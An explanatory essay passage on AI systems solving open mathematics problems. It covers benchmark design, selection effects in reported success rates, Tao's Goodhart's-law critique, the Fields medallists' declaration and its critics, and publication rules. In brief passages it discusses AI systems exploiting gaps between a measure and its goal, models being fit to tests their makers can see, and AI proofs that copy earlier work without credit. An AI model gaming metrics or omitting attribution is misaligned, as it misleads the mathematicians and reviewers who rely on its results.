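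A third figure comes from Proof Atlas, a website where AI systems have ranked the 500 most important open problems in mathematics. Leech and colleagues write that the October release includes apparent proofs of 90 of them, or 18 per cent. Oddly, the rate on these famous problems is about twice the overall rate, possibly because staff were more likely to publish answers to famous problems than to obscure ones. It is also unclear whether the model tried all 500. If it tried fewer, its success rate on those it tried was higher than 18 per cent.

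### A random sample of conjectures

Researchers can avoid this kind of selection by drawing problems at random and reporting what happened to each. Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, using conjectures from recent mathematics papers. They started with 1,924 conjectures that AI models had labelled as open, picked 200 of their source papers at random and took one conjecture from each, so that no paper could dominate the sample. They gave a model each conjecture with a plain request to prove or refute it. If it failed, a stronger model tried, with access to the earlier attempt, and then a third.

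| Model | Conjectures tried | Counterexamples | Proofs | Share answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 49 | 33 | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 15 | 11 | 22% |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 6 | 11 | 18% |

The models produced answers to 125 of the 200 conjectures, or 62.5 per cent. An attempt typically cost between 41 cents and $1.71. Each model worked on the problems that the previous one had failed to solve, so the falling rates do not show that the stronger models are worse.

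This isn't a rate of correct solutions either. A fresh copy of the same model approved 84 per cent of the answers, or about 105, but no expert checked those. Some answers also fit the wording of a conjecture but missed its point. One "counterexample" in number theory was the trivial group, a group with a single element, which the authors had probably meant to exclude. An AI reviewer classed roughly 60 per cent of the approved counterexamples from the first two rounds as "off-the-shelf", meaning examples that a specialist would routinely try.

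Even half of 200 is a far higher share than 9.3 per cent, and the choice of problems probably explains much of the gap. Few people may have worked on a conjecture that first appeared in a paper this spring, whereas Leech and colleagues describe OpenAI's 4,000 as major open problems. Readers can therefore learn very little from a success rate without the list of problems.

### Three benchmark designs

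Benchmark designers choose the problems and the scoring rule before any system starts work. They also decide who may know the answers and who marks the solutions. The table compares three approaches.

| | FrontierMath | FrontierMath: Open Problems | First Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows the solution | The problem's author | Nobody | The problem's author |
| Who or what marks answers | A program with an answer key | A program that tests the answer, then a mathematician | Two or three expert referees |
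| What a system hands in | A definite answer | An object or an algorithm | A written proof |
| What happens to used problems | They stay hidden | Solved ones leave the set | Organizers publish them all |

FrontierMath comes from the research group Epoch AI. Its problems have definite answers, such as a large number, which a program compares with an answer key. This makes it easy to test every new model on the same problems. However, the program doesn't check the reasoning, and its grading is only as accurate as the key. If 5 per cent of the answers in the key were wrong, a perfect system would score 95 per cent. A system that scored 98 per cent would have reproduced some of the errors, which would suggest that the key had leaked.

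OpenAI paid for the creation of the FrontierMath benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*. The company could also see most of the problems and their answers, which became widely known only in January 2025, after OpenAI had reported a record score. Epoch AI held back some problems to test OpenAI's models on questions the company had not seen. This precaution is useful even if nobody cheats, because a company that can see a test can use it to compare versions of its model, and over time this will fit the model to the test.

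### Problems with no answer key

Epoch AI built a second benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, from questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to answer. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, which introduced a pilot version, AI systems had begun to solve open Erdős problems, but readers could not tell how important those problems were or how hard anyone had worked on them. In the new benchmark, even a problem in the lowest of four grades of importance must be at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams must have worked on it.

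A program called a verifier can sometimes test a proposed answer to an unsolved problem, even though there is no answer key. If the problem is to find whole numbers that satisfy an equation, the verifier checks whether the proposed numbers satisfy it. Epoch AI tests its verifiers on similar problems with known solutions, and a mathematician confirms a solution before it counts. Some verifiers provide strong evidence but not proof. For example, a system that quickly factors certain very large numbers has almost certainly found a new method, but its success does not prove that the method always works.

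Epoch AI runs each model four times on every problem, with web search, programming tools and up to a million tokens (fragments of words) of output per run. It retires each problem that an AI system solves, because a later solution would not be a new discovery. Later models therefore face a different set of problems, so Epoch AI does not report percentages for individual systems. A percentage would also be hard to interpret, since some of the problems may be impossible. A verifier can check that an object has the right properties but cannot confirm that no such object exists. Epoch AI guesses that between 10 and 40 per cent of the problems have no solution, so even a perfect system might solve only 60 to 90 per cent.

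The need for a verifier also skews the set towards combinatorics and number theory, and towards questions that ask for a specific object. Epoch AI acknowledges that AI may be especially good at such questions. One problem amounts to disproving the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which OpenAI's model did in December. The verifier would accept this result only if somebody submitted the new sphere in the exact format the problem specifies.

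Epoch AI owns this benchmark and developed it without OpenAI's funding, but it sells access to the verifiers. OpenAI was the only buyer when the full version opened in July 2026. Nobody has the solutions, so a buyer cannot look them up, but it can test as many attempts as it can afford. When a company announces that its model has solved one of these problems, it matters how many candidate answers the verifier rejected first.

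### First Proof's second batch

First Proof ran every test itself for its second batch of problems, described in *First Proof Second Batch*. Mathematicians supplied ten problems they had solved but not published, each with a proof of at most eight pages. Before the test, they also recorded what was new in their solution and how long it had taken them. Four systems each had 24 hours, one attempt at each problem and no human help.

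One of the four systems was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a short prompt. The other three were harnesses, which are programs that call a model many times, divide up the work and check the results. Thirty experts refereed the answers without knowing which system had written them. An answer passed if the editors judged it essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions.

| System | Problems passed | Total | Cost |
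|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 6 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 1, 2, 6, 7, 9 | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 1, 2, 6, 7, 9 | 5 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 7 | 1 | $1,014 |
| At least one of the four | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 9 | 7 | $9,116 |

The widely quoted result of seven out of ten, in the bottom row, counts the problems that at least one system solved. No single system solved seven. Only ProofCouncil solved problems 3 and 5, but it submitted nothing for problem 6, which two other systems solved. To get all seven solutions, a user would have had to run at least two systems, such as ProofCouncil and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and then find experts to tell their 11 passing answers from the eight that failed.

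ProofCouncil missed problem 6 because of repeated server errors at OpenAI, and the organizers think it plausible that it would otherwise have passed. This is presumably why Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, gives the best system's score as "six or seven". Six better reflects what a user would have received. Momus also had technical faults, so its single pass may understate what it can do.

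The organizers first tried candidate problems on several public models, with a limit of 30 minutes, and none of those models solved any of the ten that made the final list. The ten are therefore not a random sample of research mathematics, and the test is harder than ordinary research questions of the same length. The time a problem took its authors did not reliably predict how the systems would do. Two systems solved Problem 6 almost flawlessly, though it had taken two mathematicians four or five months of serious effort. No system came close on Problem 4, which took Larry Guth about two weeks of part-time work.

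Similarity to published work seems to have mattered more. Richard Schwartz wrote problem 2 as a variation on a theorem about paper Möbius bands that he had already published, and all three systems that passed it adapted his earlier proof. But ProofCouncil solved problem 5, about a randomly disturbed heat equation, using an approach that the problem's authors had not taken, and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result.

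### The third batch

First Proof tested five systems on ten new problems in early October. According to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), referees began marking correctness, exposition and attribution separately. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the correctness scores on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0.5 or more counts as correct.

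| System | Main model | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro, with several others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

This time each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system, so the combined score was ten, while the best single score was nine. The table also shows why a success rate should describe a whole system, not only the model inside it. GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems by itself, while one harness built on it, ProofCouncil, solved nine and another solved four. First Proof (2026) puts the cost at $1,888 for ProofCouncil and $36 for Astra, so the two additional correct answers cost about $926 each.

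Humanize ran on an open-weight model, one that anybody can download, and cost about $2,000. Every answer it gave contained major errors, and reviewers judged it generally weaker than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025.

The negative marks were new, and they gave systems a reason to leave some problems unanswered. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and no answer 0. A system with probability p of being right can expect 2p − 1 points from answering, so it should answer only if p is above one half. Without the penalty, it would lose nothing by guessing. Siege, a harness from Anthropic, declined five problems and got three of the other five right. It solved 30 per cent of the problems, but 60 per cent of the answers it gave were correct. A mathematician with little time for checking may care more about the second figure.

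First Proof reports that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in the previous batch. ProofCouncil's figure seems to count the missing answer to problem 6 as correct, since the published decisions show a rise of three. Either way, ten problems are too few to measure progress precisely. A system that could solve exactly half of all such problems would solve seven or more out of ten about 17 per cent of the time. The new problems may also have been easier or harder than the old ones, and their proofs could be up to 12 pages long. Better models are the most likely explanation for the rise, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

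### What each design gives up

A benchmark that keeps its problems secret can test every new model on the same ones for years. But outsiders can't check the problems for mistakes and have to trust whoever holds the answers. First Proof publishes its problems, solutions, referee reports, code and logs, so anyone can dispute a grade. Later models may then have seen the answers in training, so the organizers need ten new problems and about thirty referees for the next batch, due in January 2027.

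First Proof tests only models that anyone can use, so that its results inform mathematicians and the public about models they could use themselves. But this rule excluded the internal model behind the October release, so no independent benchmark of this kind had measured the system that produced the year's most striking results.

A program can check the final answers of thousands of attempts, but an answer can be right when its proof is wrong. Problem 5 of the second batch asked whether a certain random process has at most one long-run equilibrium. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro correctly answered that it does, so checking against an answer key would have counted the attempt as a success. The referees rejected the proof because it cited a theorem as holding everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere, an error that *First Proof Second Batch* describes as hard for a non-expert to isolate.

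Referees are slow and do not always agree. Those who read ProofCouncil's answer to problem 8 debated whether to reject it or ask for major revisions. The boundary that mattered most was between minor and major revisions, and the organizers had a sensible test for it. A flaw was minor if the referee would trust a competent mathematician to fix it and would not need to check the repair.

*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* describes running another system, Ansatz, on the third batch's problems and grading its results with a language model instead of referees. This saves time, but the model compares the results with the published answers. As the paper rightly warns, these grades are not reviews of the proofs, so they do not belong in the same table as the referees' scores.

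The last choice is whether a correct proof should pass if it is badly written or takes ideas without credit. In the second batch, the rules guaranteed at least "minor revisions" to any comprehensible and correct solution, even if its citations were poor. ProofCouncil's answer to problem 2 passed although it followed Schwartz's paper almost line by line in places, including the labels on the diagram, without citing it. Referees found citation problems in four of ProofCouncil's six passing answers and in four of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's five. If passing had required adequate citation, ProofCouncil's score would have fallen from six to two and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's from five to one.

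Separate marks for correctness, citations and exposition, as in the third batch, let readers apply whichever standard they need. According to First Proof, ProofCouncil had nine correct answers and seven with adequate citations, so six or seven of its ten answers met both standards. GPT-6 Astra had seven correct answers but only four with adequate citations. Exposition was weaker still, with a third of ProofCouncil's answers receiving a negative average mark. A user who only needs to know whether a lemma is true can use the correctness marks, while a journal editor would need all three.

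## How benchmarks and competition decide which problems are attempted

Every success rate depends on which problems someone chose to include. AI laboratories want interesting mathematics, but they also need problems for training their models, comparing them with competitors' models and showing the public what they can do. These three uses favour problems whose answers are easy to check.

### How checkable answers train a model

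Laboratories teach models to reason partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that succeed. In one common method, a model tries the same problem several times, and a program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes attempts with rewards above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely, which shifts the model towards the reasoning that worked. If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25, so each right attempt counts for 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and each wrong one for −0.25.

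If all eight are right, each counts for 1 − 1 = 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. It also learns nothing if all eight are wrong. A problem is useful only while the model solves it sometimes but not always, so a better model needs harder problems.

Training takes a huge number of attempts, so the checking has to be automatic. Competition problems with numerical answers can be checked this way, and so can proofs of theorems stated in Lean. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* gives this as one reason AI improved so quickly at mathematics.

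Nobody has an equally quick check for a new concept. In *Terence Tao*, an interview about scientific discovery, Patel notes that Copernicus's model of planets moving in circles around the Sun was less accurate than Ptolemy's older Earth-centred system. A reward for accurate predictions would have favoured Ptolemy's system. Astronomers took a long time to recognize that Copernicus's was the better theory, and Patel thinks nobody understands the judgement involved well enough to turn it into a training reward.

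### From school tests to open problems

Checkable answers also give a company a score to quote. According to Mint, children aged nine to twelve scored 60 per cent on a set of school word problems in 2021, and OpenAI's model scored 55 per cent, which elated the company's researchers. By 2023 that test was easy for OpenAI's best model, which also scored 700 out of 800 on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam. High-school competitions were the next test. In 2025 the leading models nearly matched the world's best high-school competitors, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*.

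As models saturated each test, laboratories that wanted to show further progress had to find a harder one. They moved to open problems quickly. In *The Month AI Conquered Math*, Alberto recalls that in January 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt still put the leading models at about the level of a contest problem. In May, an internal OpenAI model found the counterexample to the unit distance conjecture during what Alberto describes as the company's usual evaluation procedures. OpenAI's routine tests evidently included unsolved problems by then.

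One advantage of using an open problem as a test is that it has no answer key to leak. The public can also tell that the problem is hard from its age and the names of the people who failed to solve it, without any explanation of the mathematics. Solving a famous problem also makes a better headline than scoring two percentage points higher on an exam.

A second laboratory can match an exam score a month later, but only one can be the first to solve an open problem. This rewards speed and draws competitors towards the same famous problems. Howlett, in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, describes the companies as racing to solve the highest-profile problems to demonstrate their models. The clearest documented case is Navier–Stokes, which OpenAI took up after hearing rumours of somebody else's success.

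OpenAI gave a different reason for testing models this way in its October announcement, writing that evaluating internal models on mathematics and other sciences helps it develop tools for scientists faster. That may well be true, and OpenAI could also want publicity, since the same result serves both purposes.

Governments and universities have also begun to compete. On 11 October, eight Chinese institutions launched an alliance for AI in mathematics that aims to bring together over 1,000 scientists. The Indian Express cites a report that the Fields medallist Shing-Tung Yau warned at the launch that China was falling behind the United States. The alliance's plans include formalizing proofs and generating conjectures, so institutions can compete on more than the number of problems they solve.

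### The kinds of work that suit a test

The table sets out how somebody could score different kinds of mathematical work, and roughly how long a verdict would take.

| Kind of work | How to score it | Time to a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Improving a record | Compare two numbers | Minutes, if the record is an explicit object |
| Settling a named conjecture | Proved, disproved or still open | Hours or days with a Lean proof, often months without one |
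| Explaining a proof | Ask experts to mark the explanation | Weeks |
| Building a theory | See whether other people use it | Years or decades |
| Choosing a good question | See what research it leads to | Years or decades |

A company that releases a new model every few months can use the first two rows and sometimes the third, but the last two take too long. A problem with a short statement is also easier to put into a prompt, formalize and explain to a journalist than one that needs fifty pages of definitions.

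A score can leave out important questions, and the rank records for elliptic curves are an example. An elliptic curve, such as y² = x³ − 2, may have infinitely many points whose coordinates are fractions. A line through two of these points, or a tangent at one of them, usually meets the curve at another, so we can build new points from old ones. The rank is roughly the number of independent points needed to build all the rest. For this curve the point (3, 5) is enough, so the rank is 1. In 2006 Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28, and in 2024 Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun found one of rank at least 29. Anyone with the curve and its list of points can confirm such a record by computer. But mathematicians most want to know whether ranks can grow without limit, and no single record can show that they do.

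Record tables are useful because they give contributors a common target, as with the unit distance exponent. Tao helps run a database of the best known values of mathematical constants, which he lists among the new kinds of infrastructure that mathematics needs.

At a Stanford symposium in the spring, speakers broadly agreed that people still had to define the right concepts, understand why a proof works and decide which questions matter. Tao spoke of an "incentive gap", according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers* (2026). His own test of success is whether somebody can give a talk about the proof, which requires an audience of experts every time. Without a quick test, it is also hard to tell whether AI systems are bad at the slower kinds of work or laboratories have not trained them for it.

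### What the laboratories attempted and solved

Thomas Bloom's database of Erdős problems is a reference work, but it is easy to use as a scoreboard because each problem is numbered and labelled as open or not. In May, Google DeepMind reported its agent's results much like an exam score, as nine solved out of 353 open problems. In its August announcement, quoted by thezvi, OpenAI said its results resolved Erdős problems 146, 180 and 183.

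A scoreboard open to anyone also attracts people who cannot judge their own entries. Tao writes that several people who submitted AI-generated proofs to the database have said they are not qualified to check them. An Erdős problem can still be a good choice. The unit distance conjecture, for example, led to a technique that mathematicians have reused.

The ten August results fit the first two rows of the table. Five improve a numerical bound, for instance on how densely balls can fill space or how hard it is to approximate the closest vector problem. The other five settle a named conjecture or a standing question, such as whether every group is sofic. None is mainly a new theory, but this is weak evidence of what the model could have done, because OpenAI had asked it to solve problems.

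What a laboratory asks its model to do can matter as much as how good the model is. After the August release, two models that were already available, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, also proved that non-sofic groups exist, according to thezvi. Their task was easier because people already knew that the problem could be solved and what the answer was. Still, their proofs suggest that existing models could have solved the problem earlier if somebody had asked in the right way. The same may be true now of other problems, perhaps less famous ones.

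Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among the 372 results in the October release, or 21 per cent. In the random sample that Jenne and colleagues took from recent papers, 70 of the models' 125 answers were counterexamples, or 56 per cent. If laboratories mainly wanted answers that a program can test, one might expect more counterexamples in the release, since some are explicit objects.

The comparison is rough because the models and the ways of choosing results were different. A plausible reason for the gap is that a conjecture in a recent paper may fail for an example that any specialist would soon try, whereas mathematicians have already tried the obvious examples on a famous old one. Lean also makes long general proofs checkable, so a laboratory can now get a clear verdict without looking for counterexamples.

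The fame of the problems seems to explain the release better. The release includes 90 problems from Proof Atlas's top 500, which make up about a quarter of it if each belongs to a different family of results. thezvi reports this count before describing any of the theorems, which shows how easily people can treat a ranked list as a score. The figure is better evidence of what OpenAI chose to show than of what it tried. A ranked list also cannot include questions that nobody has asked yet.

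Epoch AI's open problems lean towards combinatorics and number theory, but Leech and colleagues write that OpenAI's release covers most broad areas of mathematics. The release is arguably narrow in the type of task, because the model was asked to answer questions that people had already posed.

### Tao's argument from Goodhart's law

In his August essay, Tao explains why this narrowness might do harm. Besides solving problems, mathematicians want to develop theories and techniques, understand the world, train students, sustain a community, add to shared knowledge and create things of lasting beauty. These goals used to advance together. Solving a hard problem usually required inventing a technique, which other people then took up, students learned and textbooks explained.

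For example, Ernst Kummer proved Fermat's Last Theorem for many exponents in the 1840s, using a new way to deal with the failure of unique factorization. He never proved the whole theorem, but his ideas grew into the theory of class groups, the subject of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture.

Because the goals advanced together, mathematicians could use solved problems as a rough measure of all of them. Under Goodhart's law, this stops working once people pursue the measure for its own sake. Tao gives two reasons why AI is especially likely to cause this. First, generative AI is designed to produce output that looks satisfactory, which makes it unusually good at finding where a measure differs from what it is supposed to measure. Second, the industry has a financial incentive to produce achievements that are easy to demonstrate, quote and benchmark. When an AI system solves a problem, nobody has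 to learn the technique or train a student, so the number of solved problems can rise without progress on the other goals.

Lean partly addresses the first point, since a proof that only looks right will fail the check. It doesn't help with the other goals, and by removing doubt about correctness, it makes counting solved problems even more attractive.

In August, Tao wrote that excessive optimization "may" make the goals diverge. By 9 October, three days after OpenAI's large release, he thought the damage had begun. The Indian Express reports that in a Caltech lecture, "Math 2.0", he called further blind optimization of problem-solving alone "actively harmful to the long-term health of mathematics". He compared open problems to lighthouses, which help people explore a landscape but are not places they need to reach. Failed attempts and partial progress can teach more than the final solution.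 If an AI system reaches the solution too soon, people may never explore the other approaches.

Earlier in the year, Tao appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI, Howlett notes. But Bumiller reports in *Why one of the world's greatest mathematicians is on a 'war footing'* that in October Tao said he was on a "war footing" and feared that companies were using AI in mathematics mainly to test their models and not to help science.

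### The declaration by 25 Fields medallists

On 11 September, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published a declaration, which Tao (2026), one of the signatories, posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The medallists write that AI companies' push to solve problems as a benchmark harms mathematics and the people who practise it, and that the companies' goals are "severely misaligned" with those of mathematicians.

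The rest of their case concerns ideas and students, which they call the profession's most precious resources. Mathematicians develop an idea through talks, private discussions and careful writing that connects it to earlier work. When a company rushes to announce solutions, it leaves no time for this or for proper credit. The medallists fear that mass-producing "true/false" statements could destroy productive areas of research, and that ideas from AI would never reach their full potential unless mathematicians were willing to develop them.

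Supervisors often suggest problems to students partly because working on them builds skills, and getting the answer from an AI system doesn't provide that training.

A story from Timothy Gowers shows what such training can look like. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He began with cubes and wanted to show that the difference between two neighbouring cubes is never a cube. He wrote out the differences, then the differences between those, and so on:

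```
1    8    27    64    125
   7    19    37    61
     12    18    24
         6     6
```

The last row is constant. Gowers found by experiment that this always happens with nth powers, and that the constant is n!, or 1 × 2 × … × n (here 1 × 2 × 3 = 6). He got no closer to proving Fermat's theorem, but he later understood polynomials at school much better than he would have otherwise.

The medallists say AI could improve and speed up real mathematical understanding, and that the outcome depends largely on the people who control it. They call for urgent action but offer no measurements and propose no specific rule for companies, journals or universities. By 16 September the declaration had more than 7,200 signatures, according to a response published on Proofs and Prompts. The signatures are strong evidence that mathematicians are concerned, but not that the predicted harm will follow.

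### Objections to the declaration

Gowers tells his story in support of the medallists' point about learning and agrees that mathematics faces a crisis, but he did not sign. He mainly objects to their claim that solving problems is only a means to understanding. He sees a spectrum from mathematicians who mainly want to solve problems, and value understanding because it helps them do so, to those who mainly want to understand, and solve problems for that purpose. He thinks it has been good for mathematics to have both, and he does not want to tell a large share of his colleagues, or himself, that their temperament is wrong. He also worries that the dispute could split the community.

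Gowers discloses that OpenAI has given him early and free access to models but has never paid him. His research gives him little reason to welcome the company's success. His group in Cambridge was trying to make computers prove theorems by studying how people prove them, and language models have removed one of the main motives for that work.

His objection is persuasive as a description of mathematicians, but the practical worry remains. Problem-solvers also learn by trying, and many will have less reason to try if they expect a company to publish the answer first.

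Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind goes further in his reply on Proofs and Prompts. He argues that standards of understanding have always changed, and he also welcomes the disruption of a system that gives prestige to the first person to solve a difficult problem. If famous problems turn out to be easy for a machine with enough computing power, he regards that as a discovery about the problems. He compares them to finding longitude at sea, which was once a great scientific challenge, but satellite receivers now do it and nobody misses the difficulty.

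The comparison works when people need only the answer. A navigator needs the ship's position, and a programmer who uses a test for prime numbers needs to know that the test is reliable. The comparison works less well for a problem that mathematicians valued because trying to solve it produced new methods. Nguyen's employer also competes in this race, which is relevant to how readers weigh his argument but doesn't make it wrong.

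Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods* takes a similar view. It compares the medallists' fears to old worries about writing, ball-point pens and calculators, and says it is hard to argue that extra knowledge leaves humanity worse off. The medallists would probably agree, but they object to how companies choose problems and publish results, and worry about what may be lost in the process.

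The number theorist Frank Calegari criticizes OpenAI's October papers for poor writing and missing credit, but he thinks the fear that AI will hollow out whole fields is exaggerated. According to news.at's *Mathematik und KI*, he argues that a solved central problem marks the edge of current knowledge, not the end of a subject, just as the periodic table did not end chemistry. He also argues that AI rewards breadth and bold questions because it makes new directions easier to try, and that choosing worthwhile problems may become more important than proving theorems.

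There is some evidence for this. The unit distance counterexample led to a disproof of another conjecture and to Tao's common framework for several constructions. According to Leech and colleagues, someone else wrote a follow-up paper to OpenAI's October theorem on the zeros of the zeta function within days. Four other papers in the same release also cite the theorem, but the same model produced them, so they don't show that people had taken up the idea.

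The zeta result also shows how short-lived such an opening can be. About six weeks later, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis made the theorem itself obsolete. The October paper's new sieve, a tool for counting numbers such as primes, may still be useful, but anyone who spent those six weeks extending the theorem saw part of that work become obsolete too.

Calegari gives the historical example of the classification of finite simple groups. After mathematicians completed it, interest in the area fell, although plenty of rich questions remained. This supports his view that a big theorem leaves much to do, but it also suggests that people may leave a subject once its most famous problem is solved, which is close to what the medallists fear.

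### Whether prizes and journals already did the same

People judged mathematics by solved problems before companies did. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, says in the second response on Proofs and Prompts that universities and journals have always rewarded output. Departments count papers and citations, and committees compare postdocs by their publication lists. He finds it strange to spend decades building such institutions and then blame machines for producing output efficiently. In his view, the medallists missed a chance to call for a change in how mathematicians reward one another.

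Tao accepts much of this. In his August essay, he asks mathematicians to put less emphasis on being first to solve a problem and more on explaining, refereeing and organizing results. He notes that referees get little credit and that their work has less prestige than proving theorems, though the profession depends on it.

Prizes have steered research for centuries. In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way to find longitude at sea, and clockmakers and astronomers competed for it. Mathematicians chose the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven prize problems in 2000, and in 2026 OpenAI used the ones still open as a work list for its agents.

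Human rewards and company benchmarks favour many of the same problems, but they differ in what else the work produces. A person who spends seven years on a famous conjecture usually has to understand the proof to find it, and will probably give talks, supervise students and publish partial results along the way. Because of these by-products, pursuing the solution also served the other goals Tao describes, even when the prize was only for the solution. The Clay rules also impose a two-year wait, whereas a company can announce its result on the day the Lean check finishes.

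Companies also choose problems on a larger scale. When one mathematician picks a problem for its fame, thousands of others keep working on their own. One company gave a model about 4,000 problems and published hundreds of results on a single day, so its choices affect far more people at once, even if its motives are no worse than a mathematician's.

### What has happened and what people predict

Laboratories use open problems as tests, and at least once a rumour about a rival prompted one to start. Rushed announcements have omitted credit, and AI-generated submissions have piled up unread. These effects are well documented, as is the new work that some AI results have led to.

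The more serious harms are still largely predictions. It will take years to learn whether students who grow up with these systems have fewer ideas, or whether theories that would have come from failed attempts never appear. The only evidence so far is testimony from mathematicians. Vamsi Pritham Pingali, a mathematician in Bengaluru, told The Indian Express that OpenAI's model had solved "entire research programmes" and that young researchers had had little time to adapt. But many of the more than 20 mathematicians whom Understanding AI interviewed in July were optimistic about AI's effect on their own work, at least in the near future. Some may have changed their minds since the Navier–Stokes proof and the October release.

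You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, offer a simple model of how such a shift could happen. A paper has a true value T, and reviewers give it a score

S = T + (1 − q)Δ,

where q is the chance that they check it properly and Δ is the error they make when they rely on an easy signal instead, such as a benchmark result. The correlation between score and true value is then

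ρ = 1 / √(1 + (1 − q)² r),

where r is the variance of Δ divided by the variance of T. With r = 1, full checking gives a perfect correlation of 1. If reviewers check only a quarter of the papers, it falls to 0.8.

That is still high, but authors may already have changed what they do. In the model, an author divides effort between real quality and the easy signal. Let γ be the return on improving the signal when nobody checks, and let f′(0) be the return on the first bit of effort spent on quality. If

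(1 − q)γ ≥ f′(0),

the author does best by spending nothing on quality. This can happen in a field whose scores still look reliable, so a good reputation is no protection.

For correctness alone, Lean brings q close to 1 if somebody has checked the statement. But You and colleagues count conceptual novelty as part of a mathematical paper's value, and Lean can't check that. Specialists have to judge it, and their time has not grown with the number of proofs. The fame of the problem then becomes the easy signal of a paper's value. This is a theoretical account of how the incentive could work, without measurements of how strong it is.

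Measuring whether AI narrows mathematics would require more than a count of solved problems. Researchers could sort the 4,000 problems that OpenAI tried by subject and type of question, and compare them with what mathematicians were working on before. They could also track new papers over several years to see whether they cluster around the problems that AI systems can solve or move away from them. If laboratories work on the famous problems, some mathematicians may do the same, while others may turn to theories and questions that nobody has found a way to score.

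OpenAI has also gone against the incentive to count solutions by promising in October to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes on understanding the major results that AI produces. If these go ahead, they will support some of the work that benchmarks leave out, although the results studied will still come from the problems that AI systems have solved.

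## Rules for publication, authorship and hiring

Mathematicians compete for credit, and being named as an author on a paper rewards them for their work. Readers also use the names to find out whom to ask when a step looks wrong, and who has to correct the paper if it is. Hiring committees treat authorship as evidence of what somebody is likely to do next.

One list of names can do all this because the person who finds a proof normally understands it. That is no longer true when a company's model writes the proof. A model does not benefit from recognition, so the company gets it, and the people whose published ideas the model combined may get none.

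A company can accept responsibility for errors in AI-generated mathematics, as OpenAI did for its ten August results, and Lean can confirm the steps. But employees who don't understand the argument can't tell a puzzled reader what a lemma is for. Authors' names are least useful for hiring. If somebody is an author only because they typed "solve this problem", an employer can learn very little from the paper about what they can do.

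### The Leiden Declaration

In September 2025 about 60 people, including mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers and historians, met in Leiden to discuss the mechanization of mathematics. Over the next eight months a smaller group wrote the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), published on 2 June. The International Mathematical Union, which awards the Fields Medals, endorsed it, and more than 4,400 people have signed it.

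The group wants every paper to include a section disclosing the tools and computing resources used. Credit and responsibility belong only to people, and the human authors answer for the arguments and for the completeness of the citations. Since AI tools are bad at crediting ideas, authors must search for the sources themselves and say in the paper if they could not trace them properly.

To help referees, authors should give exact references to earlier results and, where feasible, a formal proof. Referees may use AI if the publisher allows it, but they should explain how. The group also asks professional societies to insist on peer-reviewed publication, because a press release can't replace it. Societies might also require a human description of the central arguments in an AI-generated proof.

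Authors could formally comply with most of these rules without doing what the group intended. A disclosure such as "we used ChatGPT to improve the presentation" takes no effort to write, and a referee can hardly check it. Under the rule on human authorship, people get credit for signing a paper even if none of them followed the proof. An author can also attach a Lean file that proves only a corollary and hope the referee assumes it covers the whole paper. The rule on responsibility is harder to evade, because the paper names the people who must answer for any error found in it.

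arXiv, the site where most mathematicians post their preprints, has added a penalty. Maruccia (2026) reports that its code of conduct makes each author fully responsible for everything in a paper, whatever produced the text. Moderators look for clear signs that nobody checked AI-generated text, such as a leftover "would you like to make any changes?" They can then ban the author for a year, subject to appeal. Afterwards the author has to publish in a reputable peer-reviewed venue before returning to arXiv.

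An author can avoid the ban by deleting the leftover phrases, even if the mathematics is wrong, and a fluent but false proof may contain no such phrases.

### Guidelines for laboratories

A company that posts results on its own website can ignore most of these rules. The Leiden group acknowledges that mathematicians have no recognized role in corporate decisions. After the Fields medallists published their declaration in September, OpenAI approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board. The mathematicians agreed with OpenAI to form an independent group instead and invited others to join.

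The result was the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its nine members include Timothy Gowers and Melanie Matchett Wood. The members accept no payment for this work and have no decision-making power at any company. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, adds that only the nine take part in their discussions and that, apart from the obvious confidentiality requirements, they have signed nothing restricting what they say in public.

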